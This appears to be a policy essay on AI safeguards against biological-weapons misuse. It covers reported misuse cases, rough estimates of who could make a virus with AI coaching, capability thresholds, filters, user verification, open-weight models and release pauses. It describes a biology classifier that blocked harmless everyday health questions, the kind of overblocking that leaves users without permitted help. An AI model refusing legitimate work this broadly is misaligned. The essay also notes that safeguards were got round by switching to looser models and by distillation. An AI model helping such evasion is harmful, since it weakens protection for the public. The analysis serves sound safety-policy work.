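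The filters let most of the work in the last three cases through by design. Their purpose was to keep beginners from information about known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, whereas these users were studying questions that could lead to medicines or to harm. The cases therefore show a gap in what the filters covered rather than a failure to block what they were meant to block.

These cases are weak evidence about what skilled users want in general, because the company selected notable ones from among people using its models in countries where the models are not offered. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

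Some of the reaction went further than the evidence. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". But Anthropic told Volz that it did not know whether the research in the first case was meant for a weapon.

Righetti's estimates suggest how coaching would change the balance between experts and others. They divide potential attackers into roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others:

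| | Biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could make such a virus without AI coaching | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make it with AI coaching | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, without and with coaching | 0.3 per million, unchanged | 0.03, rising to 0.06 per million | 0.01, rising to 0.02 per million |

The expected number of capable attackers in each group is the group's size multiplied by the share who could succeed and the share who would try. Without coaching, the doctorate holders account for 0.009 of the 0.017 capable attackers expected each year, or just over half. With coaching, they account for 0.018 of 0.19, less than a tenth, while the graduates account for about 70%. This calculation leaves out the chance that the authorities catch someone first.

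These inputs are educated guesses about extremely rare people, and they leave out state programs. But they show that if a model were good at coaching, most of the risk from lone attackers could come from people who now lack the skill. National security specialists had the same concern in a survey that Bettelheim and Owens describe. Of the more than 100 surveyed, 70% thought that AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within three years, and they saw help for less skilled people and states as the main threat.

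For beginners and ordinary graduates, a company should therefore restrict coaching and diagnosis most. For experts, it should worry more about research design and new discoveries, where a filter alone can seldom distinguish a dangerous project from a useful one.

### What the thresholds measure

AI companies usually base their safeguards on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, CB-1 covers helping non-experts produce known weapons. CB-2 covers giving more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, significant help in producing new ones. Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, and Anthropic called the resulting catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

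In August 2026, Webull carried a report that the company was acting as though its models could significantly help people trying to create, obtain or use such weapons. The two levels match the split between beginners and experts reasonably well. But they describe who benefits and what those people could produce, so a company whose models reach one still has to work out which behaviour to restrict.

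OpenAI defines its threshold by the size of the harm, and its framework counts $100 billion in damage as severe. Righetti calculates that the two AI coaches together would reach that level by raising the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. Eleven outside reviewers gave somewhat lower median estimates, from 0.1% to 0.6%. In 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

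The lab-coach threshold is the closest of these to the ranking, because it concerns teaching and troubleshooting. It is also something a trial could test, using a harmless stand-in. A model crosses it if a randomised trial shows that it enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus of a specified complexity. If 1% could do so unaided, the usual formula gives a sample of

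(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.11 × 0.89] / 0.10² ≈ 85

people per group, only slightly more than Active Site had. But the threshold is high. An extra 10% of 20 million graduates is two million people, and a company might reasonably want to act after an extra 3%. Detecting that would take about 420 people per group.

Companies act before they are sure that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to build weapons. Evaluators can't ethically test a whole weapons project, yet they need evidence about every stage of one to show that a model has crossed a threshold, while a single missing stage is enough to argue that it hasn't. Some proposals would make decisions about safeguards more predictable by adding warning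 levels below the main thresholds.

A warning level would instead concern a single bottleneck. A company might commit to stricter limits on help with diagnosis if a model raised the share of novices who recover from a planted fault from 30% to 50%. The company would choose the figure before seeing the results, so it would have less room to explain them away. But improvement at one stage may not change the chance of finishing, and a company that gets many false alarms may start to ignore them. Warning levels are therefore most useful at stages where trials have shown that people get stuck.

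### Filters and overblocking

The most visible safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies while people use the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the one used on Claude Fable 5, a powerful model released to the public that summer. When the classifier detects a restricted biology request, it sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 5.

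At launch, the company blocked almost all biology questions, including some about everyday health, rather than delay the release by weeks or months. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that rerouting these questions drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the filter wrongly caught a large number of harmless questions.

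In August, Anthropic rewrote its rules for training the classifier, consulted experts and retrained it. The number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. People can now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, but Fable 5 still sends the weaker model requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design that could be used for good or harm. The company accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology and drug development. The loss is substantial because some vaccine makers, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

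This filter still sorts requests mainly by subject. If it also sorted them by the kind of help requested, it could let Fable 5 explain a virology concept to a student while restricting advice on a failed experiment. The two would sometimes be hard to separate, because a good diagnosis of a failed experiment usually includes an explanation. But many students want only the explanation, which the filter would allow.

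The 85% figure also does not measure how many harmful requests get through, though Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions. The fallback protects people only if the weaker model is much less useful. Opus 5 wrote the complete grant application in the third biology case, so the difference in planning ability may be smaller than the company would like.

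OpenAI also relies on trained refusals, which seem to be most common for questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, among the kinds of help that most deserve restriction. GPT-6 Astra declined about 27% of the company's test questions in this category, but only about 4% of those on well-known published procedures. The difference may also reflect how hazardous the subjects were.

A filter works only on the conversations where a company has switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in coverage that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The contractors were probably less risky than the general public, but the case shows that a company can lose more protection through an oversight than it gains from months of improving a classifier's accuracy. Regularly checking which conversations a filter covers would cost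 far less than building a new classifier.

### Verifying the user

If a request's purpose isn't clear from its wording, it might be clear from information about the person making it. Under a plan from May 2025, Anthropic lets some users work without the filters after its staff check whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they follow its policies and how well they protect information. Life scientists can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a web page about one of its most capable models.

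Verifying users greatly reduces the number of harmless requests that a filter on diagnosis would flag. In the example with a million requests, suppose that verified scientists made 95% of the harmless ones and were exempt from the filter. It would then wrongly flag about 500 requests instead of 10,000, and one flagged request in 57 would be harmful. Human reviewers could handle that many. These figures assume that none of the harmful requests came from verified users.

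That condition may not hold. The government researcher whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks would probably have passed an institutional check. Some of the scientists in the September cases worked on state-supported programs with credible civilian aims. Weber wants to limit models this capable to trusted researchers, and Anthropic concluded from its cases that trusted programs were the only safe way to offer advanced biological help. But trust in an institution is partly a political judgement, and a real institution can still have a military purpose.

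Verification also favours people who already have mentors. A scientist at a large university can easily prove an affiliation and ask colleagues for advice, while a member of a community laboratory or a small company in a poorer country may be able to do neither. Companies could reduce this bias by letting supervisors vouch for individuals and approving particular projects. They should also keep reviewing verified users' conversations, because approval makes an account more useful to anyone who steals or misuses it.

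### Open models and training data

None of these measures works for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can't check conversations on somebody else's computer, verify the users or withdraw the model after discovering a problem.

Developers can filter dangerous passages out of the training data so that the model never learns them, and this protection can last after the model is published. Filtering should work best for rare facts, which may appear in only a few documents. It is much less promising for troubleshooting, because a model can learn how to diagnose failures from harmless accounts of ordinary work. Removing all of those accounts would ruin the model for legitimate science. Filtering also doesn't prevent users from giving the model documents that it did not see in training.

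Anthropic's research on distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, supports this concern. Anthropic found that the new model could help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the answers contained little about those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards did not carry over. The company has a commercial reason to stress this danger, since it accuses competitors in the same report of copying its models without permission. Even so, the finding fits the view that much of a mentor's value comes from general reasoning rather than secret knowledge.

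Users can also move to another company's model. In the first September case, a platform serving many researchers began sending biology requests to models with looser safeguards. A restriction by one company therefore protects the public only while its model is clearly better at the restricted work than the alternatives. This protection can still be valuable, as in the case where the filters left a researcher with much weaker models. Developers of open models can apply the ranking only before publication, and should test how well a model coaches people as carefully as they test the information it can provide.

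### Pausing releases

In November 2026, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also proposed legal requirements for risk assessment and outside testing. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

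A pause restricts all seven behaviours at once, so physicists and novelists lose as much as biologists. In August, Anthropic had defended the opposite choice of releasing Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter so that everyone else could use it. A broad filter can limit misuse while affecting fewer users if the danger lies in one subject that the filter can reliably recognise, but a pause makes more sense if misuse could occur in many subjects or if the filters miss too much.

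The pause's usefulness will depend on what "improve" means. A filter can score well on single questions and still miss a dangerous project spread over a month of plausible questions. Before it resumes releases, Anthropic could require its filters to detect a set proportion of simulated long, dangerous projects, including ones in which the user mostly asks why something went wrong. It could also limit how many ordinary scientists the filters block, since a filter that blocked everyone would pass the first test.
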